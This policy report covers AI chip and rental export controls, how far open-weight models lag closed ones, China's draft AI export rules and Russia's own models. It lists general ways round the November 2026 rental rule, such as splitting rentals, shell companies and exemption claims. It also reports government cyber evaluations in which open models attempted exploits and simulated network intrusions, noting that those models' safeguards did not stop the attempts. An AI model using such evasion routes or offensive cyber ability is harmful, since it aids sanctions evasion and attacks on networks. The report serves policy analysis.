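Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and each is a number that has to fit in the chips' memory. Stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Stored more precisely at 8 bits, they take up twice that. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory and usually comes in servers of eight:

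| Precision | Size of the weights | Fewest H200s that can hold them | In whole servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 10 | 2 servers, 16 chips |
| 8 bits | 2.8 terabytes | 20 | 3 servers, 24 chips |

Ten chips are barely enough for the 4-bit version because they leave only 10 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, so 16 is more realistic. CSIS's cost estimate for 50,000 H100s implies about $25,000 each, or $400,000 for 16. H200s are somewhat more expensive, and the rest of the server would add to the cost, but most governments, many companies and some criminal groups could afford it.

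Serving a whole country takes far more chips than running a single copy of the model. If ten million people each used 20,000 tokens a day, and a 16-chip copy produced 5,000 tokens a second, the country would need about 460 copies, or 7,400 chips, and perhaps twice as many to handle busy hours. The usage and speed figures here are invented.

Training a rival model is harder still, because the 16 chips that can run Kimi K3 would need about 500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A government that controls chips can therefore still limit how many people a target serves with a published model and limit the target's ability to train a successor, but it is unlikely to stop a ministry from running one copy.

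The best objection to relying on these chokepoints comes from a commentary in Just Security. It accepts that controls can delay an adversary and make the frontier harder to reach, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight releases, people who adapt models and networks of developers have spread innovation around the world.

This is a strong argument against expecting export controls to keep America ahead permanently, but a weaker one against controls meant only to cause delay. The people who adapt models also depend on a few companies with large clusters to train the originals, so a chip shortage at those companies would leave everyone else with less to adapt.

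When a developer publishes a model's weights, the chokepoint is the developer rather than the state that downloads them. Iran can run Moonshot's Kimi K3 without having trained a model itself. Denying Iran chips limits how much it can use the model, but how good a model it can get depends on how many chips Moonshot has and whether Moonshot keeps publishing its weights.

### How far chip controls have limited China

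China still has much less computing power than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

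National figures show a similar pattern to the comparison of two sites, which could mislead if China spreads its chips over more places. Okhodjaev cites a Federal Reserve assessment that the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China has 14 per cent, based on data that cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the total.

China can't easily make up the difference by building more chip factories, because the controls also cover the machines inside them. In 2022 the United States began working with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to keep critical chipmaking machines out of China, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. A Chinese designer could instead order chips from a factory abroad, but export rules presume that the most advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS gave manufacturers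 fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in China.

These measures haven't stopped Chinese production. In 2024 China launched a new phase of its national chip fund, worth roughly $47.5 billion. According to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026), DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' requests is easier than training a model, so this doesn't show whether DeepSeek could train its next large model on the same chips.

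Since December 2025, part of the gap has also been China's choice. That month Washington decided to allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, as Gomes recounts. The rule that followed limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If American customers bought 400,000 of a chip, Chinese customers could buy 200,000, enough for two frontier training clusters. But Beijing discouraged its developers from taking up the offer.

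American companies have also spent more on data centres than anyone else, and would probably be ahead without any controls. But Chinese companies went to great trouble to get American chips by other routes, which suggests that the controls left them short of chips.

### Smuggling, and supply to Russia and Iran

Smuggling is one of those routes. In January 2026 American authorities shut down a network that had bought Nvidia chips through front buyers, removed the labels and rebranded them, according to an opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation. CNAS's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) criticizes officials for mostly investigating after the chips have gone, when they could be looking for known methods such as shell companies and shipment through third countries. We can't work out from such cases what share of China's chips were smuggled,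 because a prosecution reveals one route but not how many others are open.

Smugglers can supply a few servers much more easily than thousands. Running Kimi K3 takes two servers, while a frontier training cluster of 100,000 chips would take 12,500, and the buyer would also need spare parts, networking equipment and engineers for years afterwards.

This difference probably matters most for Russia and Iran. Both face the same licence requirement as China, but neither produces advanced AI chips in quantity, so they have to import, smuggle or rent them. If they wanted to train frontier models, the controls would be a severe obstacle. If they mainly want to run models that Chinese developers have published, a few hundred smuggled servers would meet much of their need. China could also sell them its own chips, but while Huawei can't make enough for Chinese customers, those sales would leave fewer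 chips for Chinese developers.

### Renting what you can't buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the chip ban by renting chips instead of buying them. Its Malaysian subsidiary, for example, needed a licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips because the parent company was Chinese, but a Malaysian company could legally buy the same chips and rent them to the subsidiary. The chips stayed with their owner in Malaysia, and the subsidiary sent its data and programs over the internet.

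*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives examples of Chinese companies using computing power abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in South-East Asia. All of this was legal, and so was renting from data centres inside the United States.

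Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, cautions that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one. By CSIS's conversion rates, the 15,000 B200s in Tencent's much larger deal do the work of about 34,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three months.

Washington first tried to control rented computing power by collecting information about who was using it. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any whose rentals could train a large model useful for cyber-attacks. Welch (2024), in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, traces the proposal to two executive orders, the earlier of which President Trump signed in 2021.

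The proposal covered American companies and their foreign resellers, so an independent Indonesian data centre with its own Nvidia chips would have been outside it. The comment period closed in April 2024, and Okhodjaev found no final rule more than two years later.

In January 2026, the House passed a bill that would extend export controls to rented computing power. Cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate's version covers customers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only when they rent computing infrastructure, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. It would therefore apply to a Russian laboratory renting a cluster, but probably not to a Russian using a chatbot.

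The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, but Reuters reported that Chinese companies were already rushing to reserve Nvidia chips abroad before the rules tightened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). The Reuters report relied on three unnamed people, but a long public debate would naturally prompt such a rush. Russia had similarly used its years of warning to get SPFS working.

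### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule that took effect on 19 November and applies to the chip instead of the cloud service. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

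Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s or 330 B200s would reach it. INF Tech's rental was roughly seven times the limit and Tencent's about 45 times. A customer with 760 H100s would need ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is low enough to prevent frontier training at any one site.

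The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to tighten limits on their own chips.

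This works much like secondary sanctions. A Malaysian data centre has to choose between its Chinese customers and its supply of Nvidia chips, as a Turkish bank had to choose between Russian customers and its dollar accounts. The Treasury's role may explain the resemblance. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Treasury also runs American financial sanctions. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS hadn't written.

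There are several ways round it:

- **Splitting the work.** The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked. A customer could rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would be a perfectly good way to serve users, since each copy of Kimi K3 needs only about 16 chips.
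- **Hiding the customer.** Tan lists shell companies that conceal who owns a business and private networks that disguise where a user is. BIS expects data centres to investigate indirect ownership, but it has too few staff to check many of them.
- **Claiming an exemption.** The rule doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees next. CSIS expected ByteDance, which owns TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. The same chips can recommend videos and train language models, and cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor what customers run.
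- **Renting in America.** Selling chips to a company inside the United States isn't an export, so BIS has little power over who rents them there. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to try American ones.

Letting Chinese companies rent computing power in the United States might suit the American government better than it seems. American intelligence agencies can legally collect data on foreigners from American cloud companies, and a provider in Virginia can end a rental as soon as the government gains the power to order it. Chinese companies know this, which is probably why they initially preferred to rent in South-East Asia.

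Tan also sets out reasons not to restrict rentals at all. Data centre operators frustrated by the paperwork could buy Chinese chips instead. China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports after Washington extended export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Threatening a cut-off may also be more useful than imposing one, because Washington can impose it only once. The risk that Chinese chips will replace American ones looks small for now, since Chinese makers have few to export, but it will grow as their output does.

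### Which controls hold best

Controls on bulk chip supplies have held up best so far. Controls on rented computing power could work almost as well but have hardly begun, and controls on model weights are the most fragile.

| What the control denies | How well denial holds | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in bulk | Well against frontier training, poorly against small users | Several years, until Chinese factories catch up |
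| Rented chips | Untested; probably well against large clusters, poorly against scattered rentals | Years if BIS enforces it, months if it doesn't |
| Closed weights | Completely, until one copy escapes | Uncertain; a given model's lead may last only months anyway |
| Published weights | Not at all | No time |

The estimate for chips is rough. Horinger has about a fourteenth of Colossus 2's capacity. If the capacity of China's largest sites doubled every year relative to America's, they would catch up in about four years. American companies are still expanding quickly, so it may take longer. Controls on chipmaking equipment are the main reason to expect a longer delay, because China has to learn to build the machines it can't buy.

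Rented chips rank second even though a provider can switch them off at once, which it can't do with chips it has sold. The customer is hard to identify because a rental contract can name any company, whereas a shipment of 10,000 chips is difficult to hide. Rental controls also can't outlast chip controls by much, because once Chinese factories can supply data centres in Malaysia, a customer refused Nvidia chips will be able to rent Huawei's.

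Keeping model weights closed ranks third because a single leak or theft cannot be reversed. By contrast, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tighten a chip rule after it catches a smuggler, and the smuggler's customers will still need more chips next year.

All these estimates assume that the US government keeps the controls in place, but it has often changed them. A company planning a data centre in Malaysia would have seen the government announce a cap on its chips in January 2025, drop the cap that May and introduce a licence requirement 18 months later.

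## How good open-weight substitutes are and who can withhold them

In 2026 the best open-weight models, nearly all from Chinese companies, were three to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. Some of those companies have kept their strongest models closed or attached conditions to them, and in October the Chinese government drafted export controls that could apply to future releases.

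### How far behind they are

The usual way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to look up when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The leader at the time, Fable 5, scored 60.

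A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability. If a developer released a closed model far better than any before it, GLM-5.2 would still be 3.4 months behind on this measure, even though its users would be missing out on much more.

Other testers get broadly similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average overall lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, rates GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares hacking skills on short tasks and long simulated attacks.

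| Test | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Overall index, Epoch AI | Best open models, early 2026 | 4 |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Overall ability, CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Furniture assembly from photos, Epoch AI | Best open models | About 7 |
| Cyber skills, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
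| Long simulated attacks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Open models lag further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, although AISI ran only a few long simulations and treats that comparison as weaker evidence. The larger lag fits a claim in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models are more robust than open models with similar scores, in ways that tests don't capture well. If that's right, the table makes open models look closer to closed models than they are. But AISI didn't tune its set-up to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

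The estimates show no clear trend. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's overall estimate rose by a month. The newest figure in the table dates from 16 October, so the gap at the end of the year could be different.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

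ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each vulnerability, the model gets credit for the stages it reaches. The earlier stages include crashing the program, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and controlling the order in which the program carries out its instructions. The last stage is running any code the attacker chooses, which gives the attacker control of the target.

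Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. All of Kimi K3's credit came from the earlier stages. It never reached the last stage, hijacking the target, in 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average. Kimi K3's result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, which would still be far below the closed models' rate.

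The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, whereas the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

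The assessment has several limitations:

- The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards in order to measure their full ability. Ordinary users of those models have to get past the safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal choosing a tool, the gap may therefore be smaller than these scores suggest.
- The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. Kimi K3's one success suggests that it can take over a small, badly protected network, but is little evidence about a well-defended one.
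- Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only a few tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had the highest cyber score of any open-weight model in Epoch AI's October comparison. In a study published on 29 October, Epoch AI used it to attack Firefox. Fixes for the browser's security flaws can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The result isn't directly comparable with Kimi K3's failure to hijack Chrome's engine, because the targets and test conditions differed. But it shows that an open model half a year behind can still be dangerous.

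### When half a year matters

Open models' lag behind closed ones matters most when a country faces adversaries. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards, but a country shut out of those models doesn't get that time.

The gap is large in cyber operations because models are improving fast. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model of 18 months earlier. At that rate, a model six months behind would complete about 55 per cent as many steps as the leader. Kimi K3 managed about 60 per cent on The Last Ones. However, most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which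 a ministry can fix without a frontier model.

A model's value in military competition also depends on what the other side has. A research group trying to patent a drug can lose to a rival whose better model finds it first, though a group working on a disease that nobody else studies may lose only some time.

Armed forces also have a reason to accept an older model. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing values open weights partly because the government, banks and the military can run them entirely offline and train them further on classified data. A better model on an American company's servers could not be used this way, even if the company were willing to sell access.

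Once a model does routine office work reliably, its price matters more than its rank. AISI compared costs on the cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Office work differs from cyber tasks, but the same reasoning about price applies.

Routine coding is probably in this category too. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. DeepSeek's R1 impressed people in January 2025, but they think it couldn't do many of these tasks and that nobody used it for economically valuable work.

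Many organisations don't need the largest open models. Ferrari (2026) argues in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that a logistics firm, for example, is better off with a smaller open model trained further on its own data, but offers no test results. Hardware that can run large models locally is becoming common. More than thirty laptops due in late 2026 can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

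Closed models are harder to replace in office work that changes from hour to hour. Interconnects predicts that they will dominate where one person keeps bringing new problems, as an analyst or a lawyer does with an assistant. A government that loses access to closed models might therefore see little effect in its translation office but a considerable one in its policy units.

### A mostly Chinese supply

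In mid-July 2026, according to Ferrari, Kimi K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Among models whose weights were already public, GLM-5.2 ranked first, ahead of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax.

The strongest Western alternative at that point was Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 15 July. It has 975 billion parameters and a permissive licence, but it trailed the leading Chinese models. Thinking Machines has disclosed that some of Inkling's training drew on an earlier Kimi model. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, Western developers of open models would also lose new models to draw on in training.

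The Chinese companies publish for commercial reasons as well as political ones, and their policies have shifted back and forth:

| Company | Release policy |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Kept its largest Qwen models closed from late 2025; returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8 in July 2026 |
| ByteDance | Keeps its Doubao models closed; publishes some others |
| Moonshot | Published Kimi K3 under its own licence; seeks a share of revenue from companies that host it |
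| Z.ai | Kept its flagship closed in 2024; now publishes |

Z.ai changed its strategy after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Cheung and Wang quote a Z.ai director who said that a Chinese company has to publish its models to get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". A company that gains foreign customers' trust might later have less need to publish its models.

Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted revenue from hosted access. Webster thinks business is the most likely reason for the closed releases, since they bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* attributes Alibaba's return to open weights to President Xi's call for openness at a conference that July. Alibaba announced the change two days after the speech,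 which is consistent with that explanation, but Moonshot had also just released Kimi K3, and Alibaba may have wanted to compete.

Alibaba has followed Moonshot in asking outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue. Such terms matter to an American cloud company because Moonshot could sue it, but they would hardly stop a sanctioned ministry from running the model on its own machines.

Developers could also stop releasing open models for lack of money, without any government order. Training a frontier model is expensive, and anyone can use a published one without paying its developer. Interconnects predicts that Chinese developers of open models will face funding difficulties, perhaps as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later.

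### From the July talks to the October draft

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence. The limits could apply to both open and closed models, but perhaps only to future ones, and officials might drop the idea, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026).

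Later that month the Financial Times reported proposals to add AI models, training data and chip designs to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* notes that Reuters couldn't confirm the report. But on 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the list, 23 of them in AI, which made the report look well founded.

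Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) gives the details of how the rules would treat different ways of supplying a model to foreigners:

| Way of supplying a model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| An API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| A small model that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
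| Technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| A new open-source export | Could qualify for automatic licensing |
| A large model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Could qualify for easier treatment |
| A large model installed locally abroad | Can be restricted |

The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Both are official categories for data that Beijing considers sensitive. The ban would extend to AI agents that serve defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

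China's proposed export controls may also depend on a model's performance, since DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the highest-ranked models as a target. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

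The draft is nearly the opposite of the American order of June, which cut off hosted access. Beijing would leave hosted access alone, even to models that it controls in other ways, and would regulate the transfer of the technology itself. This would push foreign users towards hosted access, which is the easiest form for a provider to end. A ministry that can use a Chinese model through an API but can't get a licence to install it would depend on both the company and Beijing for continued access.

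The exemption for public technology protects copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 already in circulation, but it doesn't clearly cover models not yet published. Future open releases would probably rely on automatic licensing, which the ministry says open-source exports could get.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have published a final list by early December. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of technologies on the draft list, including transfers already under way on that date, and they must keep doing so until the final list takes effect.

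### Closing the door or sorting models into tiers

In October CNAS described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models, and asked whether that openness was ending. It had already argued in July that openness and security would become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approached the frontier, because Beijing can't control what foreigners do with published weights. The restriction on finding vulnerabilities may be aimed at specialised tools, but general-purpose models are getting better at the same work, so officials could eventually extend it to them.

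Cheung and Wang supported the other reading two months before the draft appeared. They expected Beijing to sort models into tiers, and describe a scheme that the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed at a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court in May:

1. Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file paperwork.
2. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
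3. Technology central to national security would, in principle, stay closed.

The October draft looks a lot like this, with its banned, restricted and free categories. Beijing also has good reasons to keep most models open. As Cheung and Wang explain, publishing weights helps make up for China's shortage of computing power, because developers around the world can improve Chinese models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them.

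Events since the draft fit the tiers better. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration and obtained the right to publish models and license them abroad. But the account's operators have an interest in reassuring foreign customers, and the two companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The weights of GLM-5.3 were also available for download that week.

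For a country that wants the strongest models, the two readings differ less than they seem to. Under Chen's scheme, only frontier models need a security assessment, so Beijing could block their open release while still allowing it for all other models. The Strategist expects a similar outcome, in which Chinese companies continue to publish widely but become less willing to release a frontier model "of unprecedented power".

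It is unclear when Beijing would restrict open-weight models. Webster argues that officials will do so only if they see risks that they can't reduce in other ways and that outweigh the benefits of openness. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or proof that a model can help someone make a new pathogen, might persuade them. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches its internet closely and the largest models need expensive hardware.

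Webster also points out that because Chinese models are about six months behind, American companies will probably discover a dangerous new ability first, which gives Beijing time to stop the next open release. This suggests that open models are most likely to stay available while they lag. If Chinese developers caught up, their models would be better substitutes, but Beijing would lose that warning and have more reason to withhold them. In July The Strategist cited estimates that a Chinese company might be only four months from matching Anthropic's Mythos, so Beijing may soon have to decide whether to do so.

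The next flagship models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai will provide the best evidence of whether developers are starting to restrict access to their strongest weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the hosted version. If that delay grows to several months, or the published version is noticeably weaker than the hosted one, access is narrowing for the most capable models.

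### What a supplier can still take away

If Beijing stopped all new releases, a ministry's stored copy of GLM-5.3 would keep working, but a copy that was six months behind the frontier in October 2026 would be a year and a half behind by October 2027. The ministry would have months to look for another supplier, and if Western developers kept publishing open-weight models, it could switch once one of them overtook GLM-5.3.

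Withholding future weights is also hard to aim at one country. Europe could disconnect seven Russian banks from SWIFT and leave the rest connected, but a company that publishes a model's weights publishes them to the whole world. If Beijing kept the next Kimi's weights closed to deny them to India, it would also deny them to Pakistan. To single out one country, it would have to restrict something it can grant case by case, such as hosted access or a licence to install a model on a foreign customer's servers. Beijing already has authority over the companies that provide hosted access, and the October draft would give it more control over the licences.

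## What sanctioned states have done about AI

Russia is the best test of whether states denied the strongest AI models turn to substitutes. Two Russian companies have trained models from scratch, and a third has adapted Chinese weights. Microsoft estimates that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has about 43 per cent of Russia's AI market. Iran has relied more on adapting foreign open weights. Hackers and fraudsters working for sanctioned states have kept using American services.

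### Russia's own models

Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that lost access to SWIFT in June 2022, is also a leading Russian AI developer. It launched its GigaChat chatbot in April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes the chatbot's models as pre-trained from scratch for Russian.

GigaChat 4 came out on 26 November 2026. It has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token, according to *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026). Anyone may download it, change it and sell products built on it.

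Sberbank also published the base model and intermediate results from its training. Outsiders can compare these with other developers' weights, so it would be hard to hide that the model had started from someone else's. Even if Sberbank doesn't use Chinese weights, the model's design draws heavily on published Chinese research. For each token, the model picks eight of 256 specialised components and adds one shared component, the same numbers as in DeepSeek's V3, and it uses a DeepSeek technique to handle long texts.

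By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per active parameter per token. Sberbank planned to train GigaChat 4 on about 20 trillion tokens, which by that rule would take roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations. About 1,600 H100s could do that in three months, not counting later training or failed experiments. They would fit in 200 servers, which a determined buyer could plausibly collect through intermediaries.

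Sberbank trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra entirely in an 8-bit number format, according to the model card. The Nvidia A100s in Sberbank's 2021 supercomputer don't support that format, so it probably used H100s, newer Nvidia chips or recent Chinese ones. The United States has required a licence to send H100s to Russia since August 2022, so if Sberbank used them, it probably rented them abroad or bought them through a third country.

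Yandex, Russia's largest search company, appears to have built its closed Alice AI model on Alibaba's Qwen, and has since trained a smaller model from scratch. The Alice AI model has 235 billion parameters, exactly the size of a Qwen3 model that Alibaba published in April 2025. Yandex released the smaller model, which uses no one else's weights, in September 2026. *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (Darth Sahara, 2026) explains that Yandex had to rebuild its training data when it moved from further training of existing models to full pre-training.

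Chips that arrived before the controls can train a model if it is small enough. The new model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, so training it took much less computation than training GigaChat 4. In 2022 Yandex trained an earlier model on 800 A100s. By the same rule of thumb, that cluster could train the new model in about five weeks but would need about 19 months for GigaChat 4.

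T-Bank, a large online bank, took the cheaper route of building on an existing model. Its T-Pro 2.0, released in 2025, is a Qwen3 model that the bank trained further and adapted to Russian.

| Model | Starting point | Parameters | 80 GB chips needed to run it at 8 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 4 | From scratch | 708 billion | At least 9; Sberbank suggests 16 | Released, open weights |
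| Alice AI | Probably Qwen | 235 billion | At least 3 | In use, closed |
| Yandex's new model | From scratch | 80 billion | At least 2 | Experimental, open weights |
| T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen3 | 32 billion | 1 | Released, open weights |

The minimum chip counts leave little or no memory for the text the larger models are processing. Yandex's new model is also an experiment to test designs for a future reasoning model, so its release doesn't show that Yandex has stopped using foreign weights in its products.

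### How good the Russian models are

GigaChat 4 looks competitive at running software but well behind DeepSeek 4.1 on specialist knowledge. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, it scored 71.3 per cent, compared with 61.8 for DeepSeek 4.1, 71.7 for GLM-5.3 and 77.8 for the French model Mistral 4 Large. On HLE, a test of hard academic questions, GigaChat 4 scored 23.9 per cent and DeepSeek 4.1 scored 43.4.

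Sberbank's developers ran all these comparisons, and the results depend heavily on the set-up. The model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra gives it 42.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 13.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When Sberbank launched GigaChat 4, it reported scores of 64.7 and 30.3 for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on the same two tests. The later figures may come from a separate reasoning version or from better tools around the model. Either way, the differences are too large for a lead of a few points over DeepSeek to be meaningful.

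The model card also shows that Russian developers have an advantage in Russian. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1, slightly below DeepSeek V3.2's 61.0, but did better on two tests in Russian. DeepSeek had moved on to V4 by then, so Sberbank was roughly matching DeepSeek's previous generation.

Yandex reports similar strengths. Its 80-billion-parameter model practically tied with a small Qwen model on a coding test, 50.5 to 50.4, and came first on eight of ten tests of factual and expert knowledge. Yandex wrote some of the Russian-language tests itself, based on its users' searches and questions. That makes them relevant to Russian customers but also favours a model trained on Yandex's data.

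Sberbank's executives disagree about how far behind Russian AI models are. In October, Anton Frolov, who runs the bank's work on generative AI, estimated that Russian models trailed Chinese ones by about six months and the best American ones by perhaps 12 (Фещук, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). Three weeks later, the head of the bank's Siberian division said its GigaChat model was about one month behind the latest DeepSeek (Век, 2026, *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка*).

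Frolov's estimate is more believable. Outside testers put the best Chinese open models three to eight months behind American ones, so a further six months would leave Russia nine to 14 months behind. A one-month gap is hard to reconcile with GigaChat 4's HLE score, although the two executives may have had different models or tasks in mind.

Frolov blames the delay mainly on limited access to advanced chips. He has a reason to blame chips rather than his own team, but the amount of training supports his explanation. He says Sberbank develops its models perhaps 100 times more cheaply than foreign competitors and attributes this to efficiency, though at least part of the saving must come from doing far less computing.

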